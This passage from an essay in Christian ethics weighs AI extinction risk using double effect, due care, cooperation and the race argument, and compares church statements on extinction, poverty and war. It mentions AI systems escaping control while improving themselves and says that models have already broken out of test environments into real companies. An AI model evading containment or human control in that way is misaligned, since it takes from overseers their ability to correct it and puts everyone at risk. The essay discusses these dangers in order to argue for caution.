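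Some scholars read Aquinas more strictly. Weiss (2017) argues that he forbids causing foreseeable deaths of innocent people, even if no one intends them. Aquinas's article on self-defence is about killing an attacker, so it does not obviously allow harm to bystanders. On this reading, an AI company could not justify such deaths by arguing that they were proportionate to the project's benefits. But the same reading would seem to forbid building motorways, since anyone who builds one can foresee that innocent people will die on it. Most Catholic moralists therefore accept some foreseeable deaths if the reason is grave and the builders have been careful.

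### Prudence when the experts disagree

Someone has to decide how much care is enough, and Christians use the word prudence for the virtue of deciding well. Aquinas says prudence includes foresight, caution and a willingness to learn from others. A company that ignores warnings from its own safety staff lacks prudence, even if nothing goes wrong.

Those warnings now come with figures, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, though estimates vary widely. Marks added, as Axios reported, that concern generally increases with an employee's seniority. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected other estimates of "doom", which can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control:

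| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

LeCun regards any number put on the danger as a wild guess, and he may well be right. But a danger somewhat smaller than nuclear war could still require great care.

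Catholic teaching has a principle for such decisions, taken from environmental policy. Paragraph 469 of the Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004) advises authorities who lack clear data to compare the risks and benefits of each option, including doing nothing, and to keep their decisions open to change as new facts emerge. Pope Francis went further in paragraph 186 of *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment. He wrote that if there are good reasons to expect serious and irreversible damage, people should halt or modify a project even without conclusive proof. Those who propose the project must then show that it is safe. He added that he did not oppose all innovation.

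The National Catholic Reporter calls the precautionary principle vague and much contested, because people have to agree on what is at risk before they can apply it. Delaying AI also does irreversible damage if people die of diseases it could have cured. The *Compendium* offers some help by favoring decisions that people can revise. By that standard, waiting is better than releasing an uncontrollable system, because a company can reverse only the decision to wait.

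### An invented case

Suppose a company could switch on a powerful AI now, with a 5 percent risk of human extinction. If it waits ten years and improves its methods of control, the risk falls to 1 percent. The AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the world's total. The company has no rivals. All these figures are invented.

A utilitarian who counts only the eight billion people now alive would compare two sums:

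- Waiting saves (0.05 − 0.01) × 8 billion = 320 million expected lives.
- Waiting costs 10 × 30 million = 300 million lives.

The company should therefore wait, but the margin is narrow. It should go ahead if the AI would save more than 32 million lives a year, and other small changes to the assumptions would also reverse the answer.

| Assumptions | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
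|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 320 million | 300 million | Wait |
| The AI saves 33 million lives a year | 320 million | 330 million | Build now |
| Waiting cuts the risk only to 1.5 percent | 280 million | 300 million | Build now |
| A trillion future people also count | About 40 billion | 300 million | Wait |

The two sums are equal if waiting lowers the risk by 3.75 percentage points instead of 4. Nobody can estimate the danger of superintelligence to within a quarter of a percentage point. If future people are counted, the result no longer depends on such small differences, but then the living hardly affect it, since even an AI that prevented every death for ten years would save only about 600 million lives.

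A Christian would describe the act as switching on an AI to cure diseases, with a 1 in 20 chance that it kills everyone. It passes the second step because neither the act nor the aim is wrong in itself, and it meets the first three conditions of double effect. Whether it meets the fourth is debatable, since saving 30 million lives a year is a very grave reason.

The company fails on due care because it would be leaving out a precaution that it knows would remove four-fifths of the danger. The people who will die of disease during the wait have a serious claim on its help. But the company did not make them ill, and its duty to help them does not entitle it to expose everyone else to a danger it knows how to reduce. Regulators reason similarly when they keep a promising drug in trials even though some patients will die before they approve it.

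For this reason the Christian verdict does not change when the figure passes 32 million a year, but it does depend on how much good waiting would do. If ten years of work reduced the risk only from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, it would be hard to call the company negligent for not waiting, and the verdict would have to rest on proportion. The verdict would also change if a plague were about to kill all of humanity. The company would then be like a parent who throws a child from the window of a burning house because the fall might kill the child but the fire certainly would. The encyclopedia takes this example from the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke.

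Some Christians may still think that the duty to heal the sick should take priority. They would have to explain why the company may take this risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it. Aquinas says in the same question that a private person may do something useful for the community if it harms nobody, but that if it harms someone, the decision belongs to those in charge of the community. He was writing about the punishment of criminals, but the point applies at least as well to a company that wants to risk the lives of innocent people.

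After waiting ten years, the company would have to go through the steps again to judge whether it may go ahead. A 1 percent risk still amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the company would have to ask whether it could reduce the danger further.

### The race argument

According to Nolan, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". They believe that no other company would be as responsible and that they therefore have the best chance of building superintelligence safely.

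If an act is always wrong, the fact that someone else would do worse cannot justify it. A concentration camp guard could not excuse himself by saying that his replacement would be crueller. But building AI is not always wrong, so what rivals will do is relevant to whether the danger is proportionate and whether waiting would be safer.

Suppose a rival in the invented case may build its own system now, with an 8 percent risk of extinction, and the company can prevent this only by building first at 5 percent. If the rival is certain to go ahead, building first lowers the risk. But if the chance that it goes ahead is *r*, and the company would otherwise wait and build at 1 percent, then waiting carries a risk of

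8*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*) percent.

This is more than 5 percent only if *r* is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. The company's choice may also affect *r*, since the rival might be hurrying out of fear of the company.

On this argument, the company is like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation because the patient would be in even more danger without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that double effect does not really explain why such surgery is permissible, because the surgeon deliberately imposes a risk of death as a means of lowering the overall risk. Most people accept such surgery anyway, so a Christian cannot dismiss the company's argument merely because the company creates danger on purpose. However, the patient has usually agreed to the operation, and the surgeon is not competing with another surgeon who is operating only because the first one is.

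The race argument might therefore justify some work on AI, but only under strict conditions. The company would need good evidence that its rivals will go ahead and that its own involvement makes the outcome safer. It should go no faster than it must to make the outcome safer, just as Aquinas's defender may use no more force than necessary. It should be willing to stop if its rivals stop, and it should welcome rules that bind everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that making later systems safe will take more powerful AI, but he also supported binding rules to slow all the companies down. If a company makes the race argument but fights such rules, it probably cares more about winning than about safety.

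Even under these conditions, the argument supports research on controlling AI much better than it supports building superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. If the careful company can't control superintelligence any better than the careless one, humanity gains little from the careful company building it first.

### The engineer, the investor and the user

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* says that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it". If a project is wrong, all of them may share responsibility, but not equally.

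Catholic moralists distinguish two kinds of cooperation in wrongdoing. Formal cooperation, which they hold is never permissible, means wanting the wrong to happen or choosing it as part of one's own plan. Material cooperation means helping without sharing the wrongful aim. In *Living a Christian Life*, Grisez gives the example of an engineer who keeps the utilities working in a hospital where doctors perform abortions. The engineer wants only to earn a living and support the hospital's other work. Grisez warns in *Christian Moral Principles* that material cooperation can still be seriously wrong, often because it is unfair to others.

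According to Catholic Exchange, material help is also wrong if it is an immediate part of a grave evil. When the help is less direct, people should ask how close it is to the wrong, whether it might lead others to do wrong, whether it is necessary, and whether they have a good enough reason to help.

If the company in the invented case decides to go ahead now, the engineers who switch the system on are themselves acting without due care, not just helping the company. An engineer who maintains the data centre's cooling is closer to Grisez's hospital engineer. A good reason, such as supporting a family, might justify staying for a while, but someone with other job offers would have less excuse.

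A safety researcher's work may reduce the danger, so Hubinger could have a good reason to stay at Anthropic. That reason would weaken if the company used his presence to reassure the public while ignoring his advice. Silence can also be a form of cooperation if someone has a duty to object. Hubinger and Marks objected publicly, which counts in their favour. An engineer may think resigning is pointless because someone else will take the job. This is a small version of the race argument, and Grisez replies that refusing to take part can bear witness to the truth even if it changes nothing else.

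Investors are further from the act, but a company cannot train large models without money. Buyers of newly issued shares fund the project directly, while buyers of existing shares give the company no money but help support its share price. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, before selling shares to the public. Investors who have read such a warning cannot claim ignorance, and they should at least use their votes to demand precautions. If they choose a company because it will cut corners to win, they share its wrongful aim.

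Ordinary users are usually the most remote. A nurse who pays for a chatbot to translate leaflets for her patients gives the company a little money for a good reason. According to Catholic Moral Theology's *Are Chatbots Like War?*, some Catholic scholars have argued that using generative AI through chatbots is always evil. The risk of extinction does not support such a broad rule, because the nurse neither intends the danger nor has much influence over it. But Francis says that buying is always a moral act, and that boycotts have made companies change their methods. A user choosing between two equally useful products therefore has a reason to prefer the one from the more careful company. A bank that spends millions on AI has a stronger reason, and it can make safety a condition of the contract.

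### Thresholds and expected value

Nobody has found a fixed measure of what is "proportionate". Critics cited by the encyclopedia say the condition is so general that other principles, such as those about fairness or consent, actually decide whether an act is permissible. That is largely true of the invented case, where due care decides the outcome. Moschella takes a similar view, since she defines proportion by whether the act breaks other moral norms. But then two careful Christians may apply the Golden Rule to the same project and disagree.

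Aquinas also had no concept of expected value. Riedener quotes him as saying that consequences which follow an act "by accident and seldom" do not make it worse. Riedener thinks this can't be right, because people who throw stones off a cliff do wrong even if they hit passers-by only 5 percent of the time. He suggests that Christians today should interpret the doctrine in terms of expected value or something similar. They can do this without becoming utilitarians if they use expected value only to judge how serious a danger is, and not to decide whether they may murder someone.

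Very small risks are a further problem because people cannot avoid them all. Before the Large Hadron Collider started running in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. A Christian could reasonably accept the collider on that evidence, but superintelligence has no comparable record of safety.

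A risk that falls below a set cutoff can still be too serious to ignore. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so the acceptable risk should be much lower when the possible harm is extinction. Any threshold also has to apply to the industry as a whole, because separate companies could each stay below it and together create a serious danger. If a thousand projects each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, the chance that at least one of them caused it would be nearly 10 percent.

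### Intending and foreseeing

Many utilitarians reject double effect's distinction between intending deaths and merely foreseeing them, because the victims die either way. The distinction could also let a company avoid blame too easily, since it would only have to say that it was aiming at something else.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects that intentions help us judge how people reason, but do not usually determine what they may do. The psychologist Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save a rare flower, killing a workman. We may be inclined to say that this person intended the death, but not if they had diverted the trolley to save five people. If so, we may be calling a death intended because we have already decided that it was wrong.

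Moschella gives three replies. First, what people choose shapes their character in a way that a side effect does not. Second, people have full control over their choices, while the results depend partly on other people and events. Third, anyone can keep a rule against intentional killing, but it is impossible to avoid every harmful side effect. Even an evening spent writing a philosophy paper may hurt friends who had hoped for company.

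Moschella's third reply is the most convincing, because it explains why absolute norms apply only to what people intend. It does not show that unintended deaths matter less, and she agrees that people are responsible for side effects they could foresee. The dispute makes less difference for AI than either side might expect, because almost nobody intends extinction. A Christian therefore usually judges these projects by due care, which covers unintended deaths.

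### Treating good intentions as permission

The usual mistake is to stop after the second step and conclude that the builders may go ahead because they mean well. Riedener writes that there is "no blanket permission for the well-intentioned", and the encyclopedia lists this mistake first among common misreadings of double effect.

People who make this mistake often answer a question about precautions by talking about their mission. Saying that a company wants to cure cancer does not explain how it will shut down a system that resists. It can help to ask what the builders would do if the risk were twice as high. If they would justify the project in exactly the same way, they have not weighed the danger.

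Anthropic may be "trying its best", as Hubinger believes, and still not be taking due care. A junior doctor who attempts heart surgery alone may also be trying her best, but due care would require her to stop.

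## Ranking extinction against poverty, work, truth and war

An AI company has a strict duty not to risk everyone's life, whatever good it does. Most Christians, by contrast, have to divide limited time and money among dangers that other people created. A diocese with one researcher probably can't have her study job losses, fake videos, autonomous weapons and human extinction. The churches' official texts show which dangers they have addressed, but are a poor guide to which they consider worst.

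### Extinction in the Vatican's 2025 note

The Vatican departments arranged the practical part of *Antiqua et Nova* under headings, which makes its emphasis easy to measure. These are the headings that matter most here, with the two longest for comparison:

| Subject | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human relationships | 56–63 | 8 |
| Education | 77–84 | 8 |
| Economy and work | 64–70 | 7 |
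| Society and inequality | 50–55 | 6 |
| War | 98–103 | 6 |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 85–89 | 5 |
| Extinction or self-destruction | 101–103, within war | 3 |

Dignity has no heading of its own, but the word appears in 33 of the 117 paragraphs and under most of the headings.

The departments report that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could "threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and they say this danger "demands serious attention" (paragraph 101). They call the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions "the more immediate and pressing concern" (paragraph 102). They also ask for a clear stand against technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity, to keep humanity from spiraling into self-destruction (paragraph 103).

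In paragraph 102, the departments compare AI's "theoretical risks" with what malicious people might do with it. This doesn't rank extinction below ordinary harms, since misuse could also cause extinction, for example if a terrorist used AI to design a disease that killed everyone. The comparison is also about how soon the dangers might arrive, not how bad they would be. The departments wrote it in January 2025, before AI models had broken out of test environments and into real companies, and they would have less reason to call the risks theoretical now.

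The place the departments gave to extinction is more questionable. They derive the risk from autonomous weapons, saying that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. But Hubinger fears a system that escapes control while improving itself, and banning such weapons would not remove that danger, because a laboratory could build such a system without any military purpose. The departments discuss loss of control in paragraph 45, writing that as AI models learn more independently, people's ability to control them "may effectively diminish". They ask how to ensure that such systems work for people and not against them. This is the problem of alignment, but they raise it 56 paragraphs before they mention human survival and never connect the two.

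### Extinction in other church texts

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* has 245 paragraphs and is more than twice as long as *Antiqua et Nova*. It covers the limits of human nature, the power of those who control technology, and war. When Leo presented it on 25 May 2026, he emphasized weapons. In The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he says that "very troubling voices" in the industry warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, and that these conversations convinced him AI "needs to be disarmed".

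Three months later, Pope Leo emphasized poverty. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*, reported his warning that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism". Both dangers involve powerful people using AI against weaker ones, and neither requires AI to escape human control.

American evangelicals came closer to discussing extinction in 2019. In the last of their 12 articles, they said they expected AI to surpass many human abilities but did not fear the future, because "nothing we create will be able to thwart His redemptive plan for creation". They also denied that AI could replace humans as bearers of God's image. An AI could kill a great many people without doing either, so the article is less reassuring than it sounds. The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 asks leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate AI with great care, but does not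 discuss extinction.

The Brentwood Statement, which Lifeway published in June 2026, covers wisdom, dignity, truth, trust, privacy, evangelism and leadership. It omits poverty, war and extinction. The closest it comes to these subjects is the claim that God controls the development of AI, so that "nothing will be created that surprises Him". This is a claim about God's knowledge, and it does not rule out a disaster, since on the same view God also foresaw the Black Death.

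Anglicans have mostly written about present harms. In 2018 Steven Croft, then the Bishop of Oxford and a member of a parliamentary committee on AI, proposed ten commandments for the technology. He wanted AI to reduce inequality, support human work and respect the truth, and never to have autonomous power to hurt or destroy. That last rule would cover a machine that wiped out humanity, although he probably had weapons in mind. In 2024 Justin Welby, then the Archbishop of Canterbury, signed the Rome Call, whose six principles do not mention extinction either.

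*For the Life of the World* (2020) is a long statement of social teaching that an Orthodox commission wrote for the Patriarchate of Constantinople. It has separate chapters on poverty and war, and covers technology in the same chapter as the natural world. In 2023, the central committee of the World Council of Churches, to which many Orthodox, Anglican and Protestant churches belong, issued a statement on AI. Its title indicates that the subject was the technology's unregulated development.

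### Counting paragraphs

Churches write more about dignity, work and war than about extinction, but this is weak evidence of what they think matters most. In Exodus, the commandment against murder is two words of Hebrew, while the instructions for building a tent of worship and the account of its construction fill most of 13 chapters, yet readers don't conclude that God cared more about the tent than about murder. Authors need more space for matters that are complicated or disputed, and hardly any reader needs an argument that the death of everyone would be bad.

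The purpose of a text also affects its contents. The Vatican departments wanted to compare human and artificial intelligence, so they wrote 23 paragraphs about what intelligence is, almost four times as many as they wrote about war. The Southern Baptist leaders were advising ministers, who already have to decide whether to use a chatbot for a sermon.

Paragraph 102 is more informative than the table because an explicit comparison is better evidence than a count. The best evidence would be what a church was willing to give up. Bishops would show how seriously they took the danger if they supported a safety rule even though it would delay a medicine or cost their own schools money.

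### The option for the poor

Churches also have reasons for putting present harms first. The most important in Catholic social teaching is the option for the poor, the principle that the needs of the weakest deserve attention first. Latin American bishops gave it its modern form at meetings in Medellín in 1968 and Puebla in 1979, and John Paul II later adopted it in his encyclicals. The principle draws on the Hebrew prophets and on Matthew 25, where Jesus identifies himself with people who are hungry, sick or in prison. *Antiqua et Nova* ends in this spirit, saying that the way people use AI to include "the least of our brothers and sisters" will be the true measure of their humanity.

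The departments believe AI could help to find people in need but could also create new forms of poverty. For example, it might give wealthy patients better preventive care while others struggle to get basic treatment. If companies use it to replace workers, a few people may gain while many become poorer.

Utilitarians often favour the poor too, because money does more for people who have little. If doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of welfare, then giving $1,000 to someone who lives on $1,000 a year does as much good as giving $100,000 to someone who earns $100,000. But a utilitarian would help a richer person instead whenever that added more welfare in total. Under the option for the poor, the weakest have a claim that greater benefits to others cannot simply override. A hospital that followed it would not let an AI move disabled patients to the back of the queue for costing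 more to treat. *Antiqua et Nova* rejects this sort of rationing in paragraph 75.

The principle gives Christians a strong reason not to neglect poverty, but it does not make extinction a lower priority. The poor would die with everyone else, and they have the least influence over the companies that create the danger. They would probably also suffer most from a disaster short of extinction, since a family that spends most of its income on food cannot stock up when trade collapses. A bishop who speaks for the poor therefore has good reason to ask what AI laboratories are doing on their behalf.

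### The nearness of the neighbour

In Luke 10, Jesus answers the question "Who is my neighbour?" with the story of a Samaritan who finds a wounded traveller by the road and pays for his care. The victim needs help at once, and the Samaritan is there to give it. Christians who think this way will naturally turn first to the worker who has just lost her job, or the girl whose classmates have circulated a fake sexual image of her, because they can see these victims and help them today.

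This is a reasonable way to choose among people to help, and it keeps Christians from loving humanity in general while ignoring everyone they meet. But it favours people who have already been harmed over people who will die in a disaster that could still be prevented. If the Samaritan had known that robbers were waiting for the next traveller, love of neighbour would surely have required him to warn someone.

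The neighbour is also near in this case, because the woman who lost her job and the girl in the fake image are among the people Hubinger thinks AI might kill within ten years.

### Technocratic power

Pope Francis used the term "technocratic paradigm" for the belief that technology alone can solve every problem, as if goodness and truth came automatically from technical and economic power. The Vatican departments apply this criticism to AI. They object that a few companies control the main systems, and warn that these companies could manipulate consciences and elections in their own interests. Leo XIV continues the criticism of technocratic power in paragraphs 92 to 96 and 108 to 109 of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

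This makes some Christians wary of the way engineers discuss extinction. If superintelligence is a technical danger that only experts understand, it seems that experts should also decide what to do about it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks that making later systems safe will require more powerful AI. He may be right, but this plan gives the people who created the danger a great deal of power by making everyone else depend on them for protection, so outsiders should examine it closely.

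The criticism is a reason to distrust some proposed solutions, but not to doubt the danger, which it may even make more plausible. Companies that value speed and efficiency above all else are more likely to build something they cannot control. The concentration of power that worries the Vatican because of its effect on the poor also lets a handful of executives expose everyone to the risk of extinction. A law that made those executives answerable to the public could therefore reduce both dangers.

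### Dehumanisation without extinction

Christians also believe that people can lose much of what makes life good while the species survives. The Vatican departments quote the French Catholic writer Georges Bernanos, who feared machines less than the growing number of people who want only what machines can give. The departments imagine an economy in which human labour has lost its value and "the cost of humanity must be cut". They warn that people who worship AI would become slaves to something they made.

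Suppose that in 2100 ten billion people are alive and well fed. Machines do all the work, choose everyone's news and provide most of their company. Few people marry or learn anything difficult, and nobody can tell whether what they see is true. A utilitarian who measures welfare by pleasure might consider this a great success. A Christian would think something had gone badly wrong, because people cannot flourish without working, seeking the truth and loving one another. These people would still have their dignity, which does not depend on what they do, but they would hardly be living in accordance with it.

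Lost work and widespread deception, if they went far enough, could take away people's ability to govern themselves. That loss might count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. If so, extinction and present harms are less distinct than people in this debate usually assume.

But most dehumanisation is reversible. People were able to abolish slavery in many countries and recover from decades of propaganda because some of them survived. This is a good reason to treat extinction as worse than almost any other earthly outcome, even for someone who agrees with Bernanos.

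### Pope Leo's remarks in September 2026

Mares reports that on the flight from France on 28 September, Pope Leo rejected the suspicion that experts had invented the danger for "financial or some other kind of benefit". According to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026), he asked for dialogue and research to keep AI from reaching "a point where it could destroy humanity". He thought enough people were seriously interested, but said they had to keep working: "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing's going to happen."

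He also criticised Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, without naming him. Leo had read that day that Huang claimed to have found a way to build guardrails into AI, and he observed that the same man had said there should be no limits and no government regulation. The episode illustrates the Catholic objection to technocratic power, because a company was offering a technical solution while its head opposed public control. Leo wanted political leaders, AI executives and social organisations to meet and discuss the problem.

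In 2025 the Vatican departments mentioned the fears of "some AI researchers" and then turned to a more pressing concern. Leo went further in his remarks, treating the destruction of humanity as something people must actively work to prevent. A Catholic can no longer easily dismiss the subject as a fantasy that the church has ignored.

Leo made these remarks in answer to a reporter's question about catastrophic risk. He did not compare that risk with poverty or war, and he withdrew nothing he had said about weapons in May or economic colonialism in August. He seems to have added extinction to the dangers that the church takes seriously, without ranking it against the others.

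### Whether extinction must come first

Many people who worry about AI would say that preventing extinction obviously comes first. The dead cannot escape poverty, find work or learn the truth, so extinction would end every other good that the churches want to protect. On this view, a church that campaigns against fake videos while a laboratory endangers humanity is working on a minor problem and neglecting an urgent one.

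The argument shows that extinction would be a worse outcome than the others, but it does not show that preventing it should always take priority. Breathing is also a condition of everything else we do, yet people with healthy lungs rarely spend the day on it. How much attention a danger deserves depends partly on how likely it is. Expected deaths give a rough idea of this. The figures below count only the eight billion people now alive and spread the risk evenly over the period:

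| Risk of extinction from AI | Expected deaths per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent in ten years | 80 million | More than all deaths in the world each year, about 60 million |
| 5 percent in a century | 4 million | Slightly fewer than deaths of children under five, nearly 5 million |
| 0.1 percent in a century | 80,000 | About an eighth of deaths from malaria |

By this measure, extinction is a more serious danger than all current causes of death combined if Hubinger is right, but malaria is several times worse if the true figure is a tenth of a percent over a century. A utilitarian who also counted future generations would put extinction first in all three rows, but Christians who reject that argument need some view of the probability before they can rank the dangers.

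Churches also have to consider what they can do. A parish in Nairobi can feed 50 families, but it has very little influence over a laboratory in San Francisco. The pope can ask heads of government for a meeting. The principle of subsidiarity in Catholic social teaching leaves decisions to the smallest community able to make them well. A parish can deal with loneliness or a local factory's layoffs, but only governments acting together can control a worldwide race to build superintelligence. It is therefore sensible for the Southern Baptists to advise ministers about sermons and leave extinction out, provided somebody else in the denomination takes it up.

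AI developers are the exception. They have a strict duty not to kill, so for them the safety of their own systems comes before the relief of poverty.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Other critics think the churches already hear too much about extinction. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter's signatories were worrying about hypothetical risks and overlooking the harm companies were already doing. They pointed to exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. All three concerns also appear in Catholic writing on AI, and a Christian with a special concern for the poor may well find the objection persuasive.

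Researchers can test the claim that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

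The experiment with headlines is good evidence about ordinary readers but weaker evidence about parliaments. If a committee has only one month for AI and spends it on superintelligence, it has no time left for the rights of warehouse workers, and the experiment cannot detect that. The critics may therefore be right about some legislatures even if they are wrong about public opinion.

They could not easily make the same complaint about the churches. The Vatican departments gave extinction three of 117 paragraphs and the Southern Baptist leaders gave it none, so if either group has neglected the poor, concern about superintelligence is not the reason.

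Some present harms also make extinction harder to prevent. The departments warn that deepfakes lead people to question everything, which weakens the trust that holds societies together. People who question everything cannot easily judge a warning about AI, and will tend to believe whichever politician or executive they already liked. War also makes prevention harder, because governments fighting one another are less likely to agree on limits to AI and more likely to rush its development. A Christian who works for honest news or for peace may therefore also be reducing the risk of extinction.

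### How churchgoers and the public rank the dangers

According to a survey that Lifeway quotes in the Brentwood Statement, 61 percent of Protestant churchgoers in the United States are concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28 percent are not, and 11 percent are unsure. The statement does not give the sample size. The survey shows that many Protestants are uneasy about AI, but not how they rank its dangers, because a churchgoer worried about AI-written sermons would give the same answer as one worried about human extinction.

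In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's comparison on 2,507 members of the public in Britain and the United States. Participants considered a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all thought extinction the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that going from the first catastrophe to the second is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to the first. Most thought the reverse. More people agreed with Parfit when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, and most did when told that the survivors would go on to build an extremely good future.

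The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate victims. Most Christians argue in a similar way, starting with people who exist. This suggests that a preacher who wants to warn a congregation about AI will do better to mention their children than the next million years, though it does not prove that either group is right.

Matthew Coleman, Caviola and two colleagues then compared preventing extinction with other causes in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should spend far more on preventing extinction, but they ranked it as one important issue among several. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5 percent. Participants said the chance would have to be about 30 percent before prevention became the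 highest priority, and arguments did little to change their minds.

People who ranked dangers by expected deaths would prioritize extinction before its probability reached 30 percent. A 30 percent risk over a century amounts to 24 million expected deaths a year, about five times the number of young children who now die annually. The public evidently gives more weight to certain and visible harms, as the churches do. Hubinger's estimate might still meet the 30 percent threshold. If a 10 percent risk recurred every decade for a century, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

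### Using one danger to dismiss another

Some people use one serious danger as an excuse to ignore another. An executive who opposes safety rules may bring up hunger only when somebody else mentions extinction, and call it the real scandal although his company does nothing about it. An investor may dismiss 10,000 layoffs as trivial beside the risk of human extinction. The simplest check is to ask what they have done about the danger they say matters more.

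Christians, too, can treat care for the poor as a reason to ignore AI risk. A pastor who has heard a frightening talk about superintelligence may reply that the church should stick to feeding the hungry, and feel that he has answered the speaker. His reply is a good reason to run the food bank, but it doesn't justify staying silent when a member of his congregation who works at an AI laboratory asks him whether she should sign off on the next model.

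## Choosing whether to slow AI, stop it or speed it up

A pastor can advise an engineer not to approve a dangerous model, but her refusal won't stop other laboratories. Governments might be able to stop them, and Christians disagree about what to ask governments to do. Pope Leo XIV wants AI to develop more slowly, under international rules. A group of Christian and Jewish leaders want companies not to build superintelligence until they have met certain conditions. The investor Peter Thiel, a Protestant, is more afraid of the worldwide controls that such proposals would need, and hopes for faster progress.

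### Slowing AI and governing it

In paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that people who call for "a slower pace in adopting AI" are taking responsible care of the human family, not opposing progress. Technology advances faster than the laws and institutions that could control it, and slowing down would let them catch up. Otherwise, he expects the people who control the data and computers to shape the rules.

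A city that admits self-driving lorries one district at a time follows this advice, because it can learn from accidents in one district before opening the next. The method works as long as someone survives the accidents to learn from them. It also does little about a system that escapes control inside a laboratory before anyone adopts it.

In paragraph 110, Leo speaks more directly to the work of AI laboratories when he asks people to "disarm" AI. His request extends beyond weapons, because he also wants to free AI from the "armed" competition in which companies and governments pursue ever more powerful algorithms to dominate one another. He also denies that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. His appeal makes sense as a safety measure, since competitors have a strong motive to skip tests, which would weaken if they stopped racing.

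He returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, at a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, organised with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* names the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, among the participants. Leo offered them five considerations:

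- Nobody has settled the future of AI in advance, so people are responsible for guiding it and, where necessary, refusing some of its uses.
- Machines are tools and not persons. Giving them rights or legal personhood could leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity".
- Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.
- AI must serve the common good, and its benefits should reach those who need them most.
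- People already know many of the right principles but lack institutions that can put them into practice.

The pope thought the last of these was perhaps the most urgent. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his request for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". In the official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he also says that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This comes close to addressing superintelligence, but he does not say that nobody may build the second kind of system. He was firmer about autonomous weapons, and encouraged the governments about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban.

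The main weakness of this answer is that it may take too long. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and their treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970. If Hubinger is right about the next ten years, institutions that develop at that speed will come too late. Leo himself describes international institutions as weakened (paragraph 201) and says the United Nations needs profound reforms (paragraph 226). Governments can act faster when they are frightened enough. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to protect the layer. Slowing down also sets no point at which development must stop, so a company could delay training an uncontrollable model from 2028 to 2030 and still train it.

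### Subsidiarity and strong international institutions

Leo's request for international institutions seems to conflict with subsidiarity, the principle, stated in paragraph 70, that people should make decisions as close as possible to those involved. For example, an agency in Geneva could decide what a laboratory in Toronto may train, even though the agency is far from the people of Toronto.

But under subsidiarity, the smallest community should make a decision only if it can make it well. If Canada banned superintelligence, a system built on another continent could still kill every Canadian, so governments should act together to protect people from such a system. Subsidiarity also limits what they may do. A joint agency would need authority over the most dangerous training projects, but not over whether a school in Toronto uses a chatbot. Leo writes in paragraph 69 that the state should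 intervene when necessary without permanently taking over the responsibilities of smaller bodies.

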